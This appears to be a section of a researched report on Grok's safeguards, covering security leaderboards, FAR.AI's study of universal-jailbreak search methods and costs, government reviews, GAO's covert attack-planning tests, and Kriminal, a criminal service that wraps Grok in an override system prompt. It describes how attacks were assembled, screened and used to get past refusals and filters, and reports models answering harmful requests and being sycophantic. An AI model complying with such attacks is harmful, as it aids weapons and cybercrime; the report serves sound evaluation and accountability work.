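Of these comparisons, only a monthly index from F5, a company that sells network and application security, includes Grok 4.5 in a single ranked score. F5 tests models with attack prompts from CalypsoAI, a firm it acquired, which adds more than 10,000 new prompts each month according to F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards*. The published figures for Grok are from the main score, the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), which rates the security of a model, with higher scores being better. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* describes a separate score for which autonomous agents attack a whole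 AI system and try to extract data from it.

In August 2026, F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.5 the lowest security score on its leaderboard, 45.20, and Claude Fable 5 the highest, 98.01. The older Grok 4.3 scored 70.28. Grok 4.5 was also the most capable xAI model on the leaderboard, so on these figures it was more capable than its predecessor but much less secure.

The previous month's scores, from F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026), make that conclusion less certain.

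| Model | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | not listed | 98.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.08 | 97.62 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.58 | 74.65 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.25 | 70.28 |
| Grok 4.5 | not listed | 45.20 |

Grok 4.3 gained 54 points in a month. The test itself probably changed in that time, because GLM-5.2 gained 28 points, and its developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. F5 Labs had added a new attack to its set in July, so the prompts vary from month to month. SpaceXAI could also have strengthened Grok's safeguards.

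Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 can still be compared within August, when Grok 4.5 scored 25 points lower. But because a score can move by 54 points without explanation, the gap is weak evidence of how much worse Grok 4.5 is. Neither monthly article explains how attack results are converted into a score, so 45.20 can't be read as Grok blocking 45% of attacks. Grok's rank is more stable than its score. In July, Grok 4.3 ranked lowest among the companies' latest flagship models, and in August Grok 4.5 ranked last on the whole leaderboard.

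### Grok's rank on plain requests and under attack

The clearest evidence against Grok on plain harmful requests concerns the 4.1 generation. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 27 points behind the next model on SORRY-Bench, and Grok 4.1 trailed the current GPT, Claude and Gemini models in the Qatar tests, though Grok 4 did not. In xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 was more cautious in chat than either of them, so the Fudan study may have tested Grok at a low point. None of these comparisons tested Grok 4.20 or any newer Grok model on plain requests.

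Under attack, Grok trailed the current flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic in every comparison that gave scores for both. Results against Gemini 3 were mixed. Grok did better in the Fudan and Qatar studies, but in Cisco's the order depended on the kind of attack and on Grok's reasoning setting. Deniz and colleagues found an average gap of 47 points between the kinds of jailbreak a model resisted best and worst, so the order of two similarly strong models can easily change with the choice of attacks. Grok 4.1 Fast also resisted attacks better than Qwen3-VL and Doubao, although both were much safer than Grok on the benchmarks.

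Grok ranked last of five models on ordinary prompts but second when someone was trying to trick it. The choice of requests may explain the difference. The Fudan attack test used 100 plainly harmful requests, such as how to make LSD at home, which Grok is supposed to refuse under xAI's policy. The benchmarks covered a wider range, including things xAI may not mind Grok answering. A jailbreak can also make a harmful request easier to recognize, because an elaborate persona or a block of cipher text is a sign that the user wants something forbidden. But Grok also came last on StrongREJECT, where some prompts used a well-known persona, which counts against this second explanation. The researchers could have tested both explanations by sending the same 100 requests without any jailbreak, but they published no such results.

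## What it costs to find a reliable jailbreak for Grok

An average as low as the 0.73% that SpaceXAI reported for jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 can still hide dozens of reliable attacks. Suppose that 63 attacks out of 1,000 each work on three-quarters of the requests in one subject out of five, and that the other 937 never work. The average success rate is

0.063 × 0.75 × 0.2 ≈ 0.9%

but an attacker who finds one of the 63 can reuse it for most requests in that subject. What matters to that attacker is how much the search costs.

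In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, estimated the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and for the flagship models of three rivals. It announced the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and described the method in a technical paper, *AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, each a reusable attack that works on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. A random search of 1,000 attacks found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5.

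### Assembling and grading the attacks

The researchers collected 67 attack elements, mostly from academic papers, code repositories and forums where people trade jailbreaks, and added a few of their own. Some elements contain the harmful request, while others disguise it, make the model more likely to comply, or draw out more after the first answer. They usually adapted what they found, because developers patch the exact wordings that circulate.

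A program then combined the elements into complete attacks. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so the researchers tested 1,000 that the program drew at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together from elements that tend to work in practice. Unlike NeuralTrust's attacks, these were all static, meaning that the program sent the same text whatever the model replied.

The 360 harmful requests include 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half openly state a harmful purpose, and the other half state no purpose but ask for technical details with hardly any legitimate use. Outside experts reviewed the technical half and agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where harmful and ordinary industrial questions overlap. An attack has to succeed on 54 of a domain's 72 requests to count as universal, so even one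 that worked on every openly harmful request would also have to succeed on half of the technical ones.

Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed on all three. This standard is much stricter than Holistic AI's 2025 scoring, under which a model could fail just by adopting a persona.

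FAR.AI's red-teamers also labelled 600 answers by hand. The automated grader missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers, so the published counts are more likely too low than too high. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely enough to count.

Testing every attack on every request would have taken too many prompts, so the researchers screened the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on another 24, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the full 72. The first screen rejects few good attacks, since one with a true success rate of 75% would fail it less than 3% of the time. The first screen alone took 60,000 prompts per model, and the whole study took several hundred thousand.

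### Grok and Gemini broke, Claude and GPT did not

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

The 95% interval for the share of random attacks that were universal runs from 5% to 8% for Grok and from about 1% to 3% for Gemini, so chance does not explain why Grok ranks below Gemini.

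The guided search is more worrying. Of the attacks the red-teamer assembled, 77% were universal against Grok in at least one domain, so someone with that much experience would usually need only one or two tries to find one. The red-teamer had not tailored the attacks to Grok, and had to spread them evenly over 23 basic approaches instead of concentrating on the best one. Experience did not uncover a different kind of weakness, though, because guided attacks did well in almost the same domains as random attacks, with a correlation of 0.93 across Grok and Gemini.

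The test settings did not disadvantage Grok. It ran at its highest reasoning level, which should have helped it, while the researchers first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's results were not limited to one release from each company.

Those models can still be jailbroken. Pliny jailbroke Claude Fable 5 before using the same approach on Grok 4.5. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that every system the institute had tried was still vulnerable, although some had gone from resisting for ten minutes to resisting for seven hours within six months.

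### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that the researchers spent about $3,650 on Grok ($58 × 63 jailbreaks) and about $5,000 on Gemini. For Grok's cyber domain alone, the average is $24. The average for one domain can be lower than the overall average because an attack that works in three of the five domains counts only once overall but once in each of those three domains, and each domain's average includes only that domain's spending.

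The technical paper does not support the launch post's claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain tested. An attack counted if it was universal in just one domain. Those found at random tended to work in only one, and none was universal against Grok 4.5 in biology.

An attacker also needs one jailbreak, not 63, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. The researchers therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries attacks in random order and stops at the first one that proves reliable. Roughly,

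cost ≈ price per request × requests spent on each attack × attacks tried before one succeeds

with an upward correction if the successful attacks are near-duplicates. This attacker also screens each attack on eight requests and drops it unless at least four work. The survivors go through a test of 103 requests in total, enough to distinguish fairly reliably between an attack that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. If a share *s* of the attacks survives the screen, the average number of requests per attack is

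8 + 95 × *s*

For Grok's cyber domain, this estimate is $206. An attacker who skipped the screen and spent 103 requests on every attack would pay $954. The screen must therefore have cut the average to about 22 requests per attack (103 × 206 ÷ 954), so roughly 15% of the attacks passed it.

Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to jailbreak under the first method, at $24, but under the second it is the most expensive of the four domains that broke, at $206. Near-duplicates probably explain part of the reversal. Attacks that only just reached the 75% threshold may explain some of the rest, because the second method gives them less weight. For someone who needs a single jailbreak, $206 is the better figure, and it is still very little money.

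Both figures cover only the charges for using the model. According to the launch post, anyone could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine, but FAR.AI's staff also had to adapt them and build the software that combines and grades them. The researchers acknowledge that their cost figures assume an attacker who already has these tools. For anyone else, the figures indicate only which model is harder to break.

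If a search finds no universal jailbreak, there is nothing to divide the spending by. The researchers can only work out how common such attacks might be without turning up in the sample. If a share *p* of all the possible attacks were universal, the chance of missing them in 1,000 random draws would be

(1 − *p*)^1000

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, or one attack in 334. An attacker would therefore have to try at least 334 attacks on average, which the researchers estimate would cost more than $14,200. They cannot give an upper limit because the pool may contain no universal jailbreak for that model.

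The $14,200 bound is the least reliable number in the study. It works out to about $43 for each of the 334 attacks. On a model that refuses nearly everything, almost every attack fails the screen after eight requests, so each request would have to cost more than $5, whereas the random search on Grok took at least 40,000 requests and cost about $3,650, or at most 9 cents a request. The paper also gives the same bound with and without the screen, and the same one for all four models in biology, even though its formula uses each model's own price.

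The bound seems to be a common ceiling for an attacker who sends the full 103 requests for every attack. With the screen, it would be nearer $1,100, or five to eleven times Grok's cost in the domains where Grok broke. FAR.AI's headline claim of a spread "over a hundredfold" is therefore hard to defend. The ranking is much better supported. It stayed the same at every setting the researchers tried, and luck cannot explain why the same 1,000 attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks on one model and none on another.

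### Why biology held

Biology was the only domain in which neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. When the researchers tested Grok 4.3 two weeks earlier, the guided search found ten in biology. In each of the other four domains, they found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more, and the random search found more in total for Grok 4.5.

Filters are the most likely explanation. The researchers also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak and recorded how often the API rejected a request before the model generated anything. The table shows those rates for Grok 4.5 next to the second cost estimate.

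| Domain | Plain requests blocked before the model answered | Technical requests answered without a jailbreak, of 36 | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 81–83% | 1 | none found |
| Chemical | 39% | 0 | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3–8% | 7 | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | 4 | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | 3 | $206 |

Gemini shows the same pattern. Google's API blocked at least 97% of the biological requests and at most 3% of those in any other domain. The random search found universal jailbreaks for Gemini in every domain except biology. Judging by the zero in the table, Grok 4.5 still had no filter that caught plainly malicious cyber requests.

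Davies reported a similar imbalance across the models the UK institute had tested. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put much of their effort into safeguards against biological weapons, and that work does little to stop someone who wants help with explosives or malware.

Grok's API blocked 39% of the plain chemical requests and Grok answered none of the rest, yet on the second estimate a jailbreak cost least to find in chemistry. Disguised requests evidently got past the filter. By contrast, OpenAI's API blocked fewer than 3% of the chemical requests to GPT-5.6 Sol up front, and still no attack on that model was universal. A model can evidently resist universal attacks without a broad filter on incoming requests, perhaps because of better training or checks on its answers.

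The fall from ten attacks to zero does not prove that SpaceXAI improved its biology filter. FAR.AI published no blocking rates for Grok 4.3, so the cause could be better training instead. The ten attacks may also have been variations on one idea, which a single patch could have blocked.

Some jailbreaks could still have worked even though the count was zero. An attack whose success rate on the biological requests fell from 76% to 70% would drop out of the count but still be very useful to an attacker. The grader also performed worst in biology, where it missed a third of the real jailbreaks. If it had missed them evenly across attacks, even a perfect attack would have scored 67% and failed to qualify. The misses must have been somewhat uneven, because ten attacks did qualify on Grok 4.3.

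The dollar bound is weak evidence that biology was harder to break than cyber. At 9 cents a request, the reasoning behind it gives a minimum of only about $240 for Grok in biology, hardly more than the cyber estimate. The failure of all 500 guided attacks is better evidence.

### Plain requests and stated intent

The requests sent without a jailbreak also test xAI's policy of refusing users who show clear criminal intent. Grok 4.5 answered none of the 180 requests that stated a harmful purpose, but it answered 15 of the 180 technical requests that did not. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each answered one, and Claude answered none. The researchers counted a request as answered if any of ten tries succeeded, so a user who asked only once would have got an answer less often.

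Grok answered those 15 requests despite recognising the danger. When the researchers asked each model to label the requests, Grok marked all but one of the 360 as harmful, although this count includes any that the filter blocked. Eleventh Hour had found the same gap between recognising harm and refusing in Grok 4. By July 2026 the gap was far narrower and, as one would expect from the policy, what remained involved dangerous questions from people who do not state a motive.

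### The API and the system prompt

FAR.AI ran all its tests through the developers' APIs. *AI Security Leaderboard* says each attack was sent as a single user message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. But it also lists the system prompt as one place where an attack can put text, such as a persona, which seems inconsistent with sending a single user message. The paper doesn't mention the testers adding a protective system prompt.

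The results therefore show how well Grok's safeguards resist someone who buys API access to misuse it, but not how well Grok would resist misuse when a business adds its own careful system prompt.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the ranking. Under this standard, no known or easily discovered attack of the kind it tested should reliably get a model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers may choose their own defences, but the researchers recommend several layers: independent filters on requests and answers, monitors that watch the model's reasoning and internal signals, training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions, and tests that combine attacks instead of trying them one at a time.

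Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet this standard. FAR.AI argues that this failure is inexcusable because other companies already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. The results for Claude and GPT support the claim that these attacks can be stopped, though the researchers say the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated work. Greater intelligence alone is not enough either, since Davies found that a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks.

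However, the standard does not limit how many harmless requests a model may refuse. A developer could meet it by blocking whole subjects, which would make the model less useful to customers. Anthropic's API blocked all 360 harmful requests before Claude Fable 5 could answer, but FAR.AI did not report how the same filter handles ordinary questions from a microbiologist or a security engineer.

Passing is also meant to be fairly easy. The launch post calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and adds that FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is not the hardest possible because it leaves out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees a refusal, changes the prompt and tries again. Those attacks cost more to run but can work on models that resist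 every static attack. Leaving them out hardly matters for Grok, since simpler attacks were enough to jailbreak it.

A universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 reliably produces detailed answers, but FAR.AI did not check whether those answers were correct. Its labellers were red-teamers, not chemists or weapons specialists, and they judged only whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, though FAR.AI cites newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. FAR.AI plans to measure capability in later editions.

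FAR.AI intends to update the ranking as new models come out. Its *News* page, last updated on 22 September 2026, lists no result for Grok 4.6 or Grok 4.7. The cyber figures are the most likely to be out of date, because SpaceXAI described new safeguards against cyberattacks in its card for Grok 4.6. Grok 4.7's safeguards may be stronger still. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranked it third with a score of 93.31, after Grok 4.5 had come last in August, but scores on that index have swung widely from month to month.

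## Government reviews and evidence of criminal use

Several US government agencies have reviewed Grok, but most have not made the results public. Much of the public record comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (late February 2026), which relies heavily on unnamed officials.

### Early reviews by the NSA and the Pentagon

In November 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA) carried out a classified review of large language models. According to the Journal's sources, the NSA found security concerns in Grok that it did not find in other models, including Anthropic's Claude. These concerns discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

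Grok 3 came out three months after the review, so the NSA almost certainly reviewed an older model than the ones outsiders jailbroke in 2025. "Security concerns" may also not refer to weak refusals, since an intelligence agency might worry just as much about where a company stores its customers' data. The review suggests that Grok stood out early, but it is poor evidence of how readily Grok answers harmful requests.

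Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office declined to use Grok, partly because it considered the safeguards weak and the sources of the training data hard to trace. The Journal's sources also said that xAI had done too little red-teaming. This is easy to believe, since Grok 3 was later vulnerable to jailbreaks that xAI could have found online.

People who had more recently reviewed Grok for the government told the Journal that it was unusually susceptible to data poisoning, in which false or manipulated material corrupts the data a model learns from. Poisoned data could affect a model's answers to all users, rather than in a single conversation as a jailbreak does. *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) points out that xAI has trained Grok on data from users of X. The reviewers' claim is plausible because anyone can post on X, but the Journal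 does not describe the tests behind it.

### What the GSA tested

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges purchases for the federal government. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described its red-teaming in August 2025 in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. The agency was studying how well models withstand attacks and whether they produce hate speech. It tested models with no system prompt, then with a system prompt, and then with a "negative" one, presumably written to encourage bad behaviour. GSA approves models by family, so it evaluated Grok 3 and Grok 4 together.

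In principle, this design was better than SplxAI's, which left out hostile system prompts. But Whitman also said that GSA accesses commercial models through cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure, where Grok 3 had become available. If Microsoft's content filter was on, GSA tested Grok with protection that customers of xAI's own API do not get.

In September 2025 GSA agreed a deal with xAI that let federal agencies buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents until March 2027. GSA's announcement covers the price, the training on offer and the engineers xAI would provide, but gives no safety results. An unnamed GSA official described the clearance in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The official said that GSA's safety team tried to reproduce the problems people had reported with Grok, looked for systemic bias and tried to identify the root cause, and that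 the office of the chief data officer then decided agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines.

These problems were mainly Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. A team could conclude that Grok 4 no longer produced such posts without learning whether it would explain how to make a nerve agent. Neither Whitman nor the unnamed official mentioned requests for help with weapons or crime, and a red-teaming guide in GSA's public code gives toxicity and misinformation as examples of harms to test for. The clearance therefore doesn't contradict the findings of the private testers, who mostly tested for other harms.

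GSA also did not offer Grok on USAi, its platform where federal employees can try different models, though other companies with GSA deals already had models there. Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* attributes the delay to continuing internal safety tests. By February 2026, according to the Journal, GSA officials had been told to put xAI's logo on USAi. The logo went up, but Grok remained unavailable, largely because of safety concerns.

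By then a GSA team had sent senior officials a report that described Grok's safety failures as part of "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". This is the most useful sentence from the agencies' reviews because the Journal quotes it directly from the report. "Unguarded configurations" probably means settings like the one Whitman described, with no system prompt. If so, GSA had found much the same weakness as SplxAI.

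That reading would also explain how one agency could both clear Grok 4 and warn about it, since an office that writes a careful system prompt is not using an unguarded configuration. But an office could forget to write one, or an employee might get around it. Wilkins reports in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed* that the concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA, and that the agency considered Grok too easy to manipulate and too sycophantic (too eager to please its user).

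Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, told the Journal that the agency had followed its established procedures and would keep Grok "on schedule". He probably meant GSA's list of approved products, which the agency calls a schedule. In the statement, he did not address the report's findings.

Better evidence may come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates advanced models. In March 2026, GSA announced that CAISI would help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. In May, xAI agreed to let CAISI test its models before release. The agreement itself doesn't show how well Grok's safeguards work, and CAISI may choose to test Grok with them off.

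### The Pentagon's decision to use Grok

In the week of the Journal's report, the Pentagon agreed to let Grok into classified systems. Officials at several agencies had already raised concerns, according to GigaLaw's *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot*. Security companies had also published plenty of evidence that Grok was easy to jailbreak. The Pentagon's responsible AI team had circulated memos about Grok's safety. According to the Journal's sources, the team's chief, Matthew Johnson, left that month partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Johnson said only that he was proud of his team.

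Nothing public suggests that the Pentagon based its decision on its own tests, which would have made the decision evidence in Grok's favour. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude in every lawful scenario, and xAI agreed to allow such use of Grok. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at a Washington think tank, told the Journal that he did not consider the two models peers in performance. The contract terms explain the choice at least as well as a safety finding would.

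The military may also need refusals less than the public does. US officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary. That is useful in war games, even though a chatbot that readily plans attacks is dangerous in a consumer app.

In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask whether the Pentagon had put Grok through any of the testing and evaluation it usually requires (Warren, 2026). She also asked what the NSA and GSA had found and whether xAI had been made to fix it. Warren and Wilkins both take their accounts of those findings from the Journal, so neither independently confirms its reporting.

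Branch, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, notes that the Energy Department was also trying Grok at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, while its own inventory listed pre-deployment testing as "in-progress". The American Bazaar cites a Reuters count in which Grok appeared in only three of more than 400 federal AI uses documented for 2025, mostly for tasks such as drafting documents. Agencies may have avoided Grok for safety reasons, but they also had little time to adopt it, since xAI's deal with GSA came only in September of that year.

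### GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has published more than the other agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests it ran that spring on the four most used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. Two plans were for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and two were for attacks on the electrical grid. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. None of the private testers checked Grok's weapons instructions as thoroughly.

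Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. The account suspensions suggest that GAO ran into monitoring, a layer that outside tests seldom reach. GAO does not name the company that suspended an account, but the investigators still got their plan despite the suspension.

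GAO also does not reveal which platform wrote which plan. It randomly assigned the platforms to the two scenarios and to the letters A to D, as Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains. Grok is therefore as likely to have planned the bombing as an attack on the grid. Even if GAO had named the platforms, one plan from each would be far too little evidence to rank them. The tests show that a determined user could get Grok to help plan a serious attack, but they give no reason to think Grok was worse than its rivals at preventing this.

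GAO's result is compatible with FAR.AI's study that July, in which Claude and GPT resisted every attack and Grok did not, because the two tests set very different tasks. FAR.AI counted only attacks that could be reused, whereas GAO needed a single plan from each platform and could spend hours getting it. A model that resists reusable attacks can still produce one harmful plan for a patient user.

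GAO says the information in the plans was not new, but the platforms put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. This serious claim about how much AI helps an attacker depends on how fast the same people would have worked without AI. GAO mentions no comparison group in its summary, and it acknowledges that the time would vary with the topic and the user's experience.

### Kriminal, a paid service built on Grok

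These tests show what an attacker could do, but in August 2026 ThreatDown, the business security arm of the software company Malwarebytes, reported that people were already selling access to a jailbroken Grok. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examines Kriminal, a website that offers criminals a chatbot with no restrictions for $12.99 to $99 a month, or ten cents a message. Its paid features include writing code to exploit security flaws, compiling files on people and creating false identities.

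The main evidence for the link to Grok is the website's code. ThreatDown found a list of suppliers in it, each next to a link to the page where Kriminal's operators top up their credit. The list described xAI as the "primary inference engine for all chat and agent runs", and the operators had no obvious reason to invent a supplier in a list they used to pay bills. The list also included Mistral and Llama models for specialist tasks. Elsewhere, the service offered Anthropic's Claude for long documents, but the code did not show how Kriminal got access to it.

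ThreatDown also asked the chatbot to drop its persona and name the underlying model. It answered that it was Grok 4, made by xAI. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats this as a second, independent confirmation, but ThreatDown called such answers "suggestive, not evidence", because operators can make a chatbot say whatever they like.

The code listed versions of Grok 3, but the chatbot's replies identified it as Grok 4. The operators may have upgraded without updating their list, or the replies may have been wrong, as language models' descriptions of themselves often are. The link to xAI is well supported, but the version is uncertain. If Kriminal ran on Grok 3, it exploited a model that was 18 months old and notoriously easy to jailbreak, so its existence is very little evidence about Grok 4.5 or 4.6.

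Kriminal's advertising told customers that the service was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but the evidence contradicts this. When ThreatDown asked for the chatbot's instructions, the chatbot returned a block of text that Kriminal added to every request to override the model's safety rules. ThreatDown's article does not report any harmful requests put to the service, so the evidence for how well the override worked comes mainly from Kriminal's advertising.

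xAI's rules forbid both halves of the business. The acceptable use policy, as SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) notes, bans jailbreaking and the resale of Grok's output. ThreatDown argues that such services are hard to stop because each supplier sees only its own part. The payment company sees a payment, for instance, but not what it bought. This is a weak excuse for the company that supplies the model. If Kriminal worked as its code indicates, xAI received the override text together with the customers' questions, over and over, from accounts that it was billing. A search for the repeated text could have found them.

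In February 2025 a seller on BreachForums, a marketplace for cybercriminals, offered a tool that used a system prompt to get around Grok's safeguards, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. xAI had not yet opened Grok 3's API, so the tool probably ran on an older model. Vitaly Simonovich of the security firm Cato Networks, which studied the tool, said xAI could in theory recognise such system prompts and cut off the accounts, but sellers would keep coming back with new ones.

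Resale makes the cost of finding a jailbreak less of an obstacle. FAR.AI estimated that cost at $206 for Grok 4.5's cyber domain, which sixteen customers on Kriminal's cheapest paid plan would cover in a month. Those customers wouldn't need any skill at jailbreaking.

Still, one shop doesn't show how common this is. Kriminal's home page claimed some 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, and nobody has verified either number. Even if both are right, that is an average of eight messages per user, and all the messages together would be worth about $1,840 at the listed price. Criminals also have many alternatives. SiliconANGLE cites a ThreatDown count of 6,644 openly published models labelled as uncensored or similar, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Many of the people who downloaded them will have done so for legal reasons, and a rented Grok may well be more capable than most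 of those models, but a criminal whom xAI cut off could easily find a replacement.

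## How xAI responded

In late 2024, before xAI released Grok 3, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told the company that attackers could use prompt injection to change Grok's answers or leak a user's data. Over several weeks he answered xAI's questions about how serious the attacks were and how they would reach users. xAI then closed all his reports as "Informational", a label that usually means a company has noted a problem but will not treat it as a security flaw. Rehberger published his findings that December, and Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, concluded that xAI did not seem to be taking the problem seriously.

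xAI had some excuse. Other AI companies had released products with the same weakness, and nobody had a complete cure. But Grok's system prompt also began with the user's name, X handle and location, so planted text could mislead only the people in one country, or a single named person. xAI could have removed those details without solving prompt injection in general.

### Quick fixes to Grok 3 and Grok 4

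xAI reacted faster in February 2025. Linus Ekenstam, who had struggled to reach xAI about Grok 3's chemical weapons instructions, later called the company "very responsive", and Grok stopped answering his original requests. But the next model, Grok 4, gave out the same kind of instructions five months later.

Eleventh Hour, the LessWrong tester, saw new filters in Grok 4 by 15 July 2025, within a week of the model's release. The filters seemed to detect certain words in requests about chemical weapons, biological weapons and self-harm. According to the tester, they stopped none of the methods in the original post. The next day Eleventh Hour spoke briefly with a member of xAI's safety staff and passed on further findings, but noticed no more changes after that.

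A word filter is quick to build and easy to avoid, since a user can describe the same thing differently. xAI later described its filters as "model-based", meaning that a classifier judges each request instead of checking it against a list. Eleventh Hour may have been wrong about how the filters worked, or xAI may have replaced them in the following weeks. A poor classifier that reacts mainly to obvious words would also look like a word list to outside testers.

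In the same week, xAI was much more open about two other faults in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and picked up a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what Elon Musk or xAI had said. The company explained both causes on X and published the changes to its prompts, as Nolan reported. xAI had good reason to discuss the weapons answers privately, because a detailed public explanation could have helped attackers. Still, it could have announced which subjects it now blocked without revealing how it blocked them.

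### Six weeks without a model card

Grok 4 came out on 9 July without a model card, and xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, disputed the claim that the company had done no safety testing. He posted, without giving results, that it had run "dangerous capability evals".

Even if true, this did not address Eleventh Hour's findings, because dangerous-capability tests do not measure how often a model refuses. If the tests had shown that Grok 4 knew a lot about weapons, the lack of refusals would have been more worrying.

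Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a safety report "reckless" and asked whether the unpublished tests had shown a need for more safeguards. The question was fair, and the model card that xAI published on 20 August suggests that they had. In it, xAI reported that Grok 4 beat human experts at finding mistakes in biology lab procedures (47% against 38.4%) and at solving virology problems, and gave these capabilities as its reason for adding filters against bioweapons. Google and OpenAI had also released models before their safety reports, as Nolan noted, but xAI had not published a report for any earlier Grok model either.

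### How Grok 4 scored close to zero

xAI admitted in the card that earlier Groks had been willing to help with serious crime and that injected instructions could hijack them. It then reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of the requests it should refuse.

xAI sent its openly criminal test requests first without a jailbreak, then with one in the user's message. For the API, it also tested a jailbreak in the system message. The answer rate was 0.00 without a jailbreak and at most 0.01 with one.

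Three months later, xAI disclosed that it had mistakenly run only the English requests, so the published rates did not cover the other five languages. If the full set held 3,000 requests, divided equally among the six languages, 500 were in English. A rate that rounds to 0.00 then means no more than two answers, and the true rate could be as high as 1.4%, which is still low. The untested languages matter more, since somebody who wanted dangerous instructions could have asked in Russian or Arabic.

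Even for English, these results do not contradict the findings of testers who got past Grok 4's safeguards in July. They tested the model before xAI had finished adding safeguards, and xAI's figures depend on having the refusal policy in the system prompt. Many outside testers also hid or softened the purpose of their requests, while the purpose of xAI's requests was explicit. NeuralTrust's researchers adapted their messages to Grok's replies, which is impossible with a fixed set of attacks.

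Grok 4's answer to the plain nerve agent request after the card appeared is harder to explain. The AI Lab Watch blogger, who sent the request, was puzzled too, but later added that xAI had published instructions against misuse, which it had apparently put into the system prompt in late August. The company may therefore have tested Grok 4 with these instructions before all its users had them. The blogger's result and xAI's figures could then both be accurate, although xAI presented its results as those of the versions "now available to our customers".

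xAI's written conclusion was more modest than its table. It claimed only that its measures could "curtail a majority of the risk". One result in the card supports that caution. AgentHarm, a public benchmark, asks a model with tools to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud or harassment. Grok 4 carried out 14% of them, and xAI had not even added a jailbreak.

### A framework with easy thresholds

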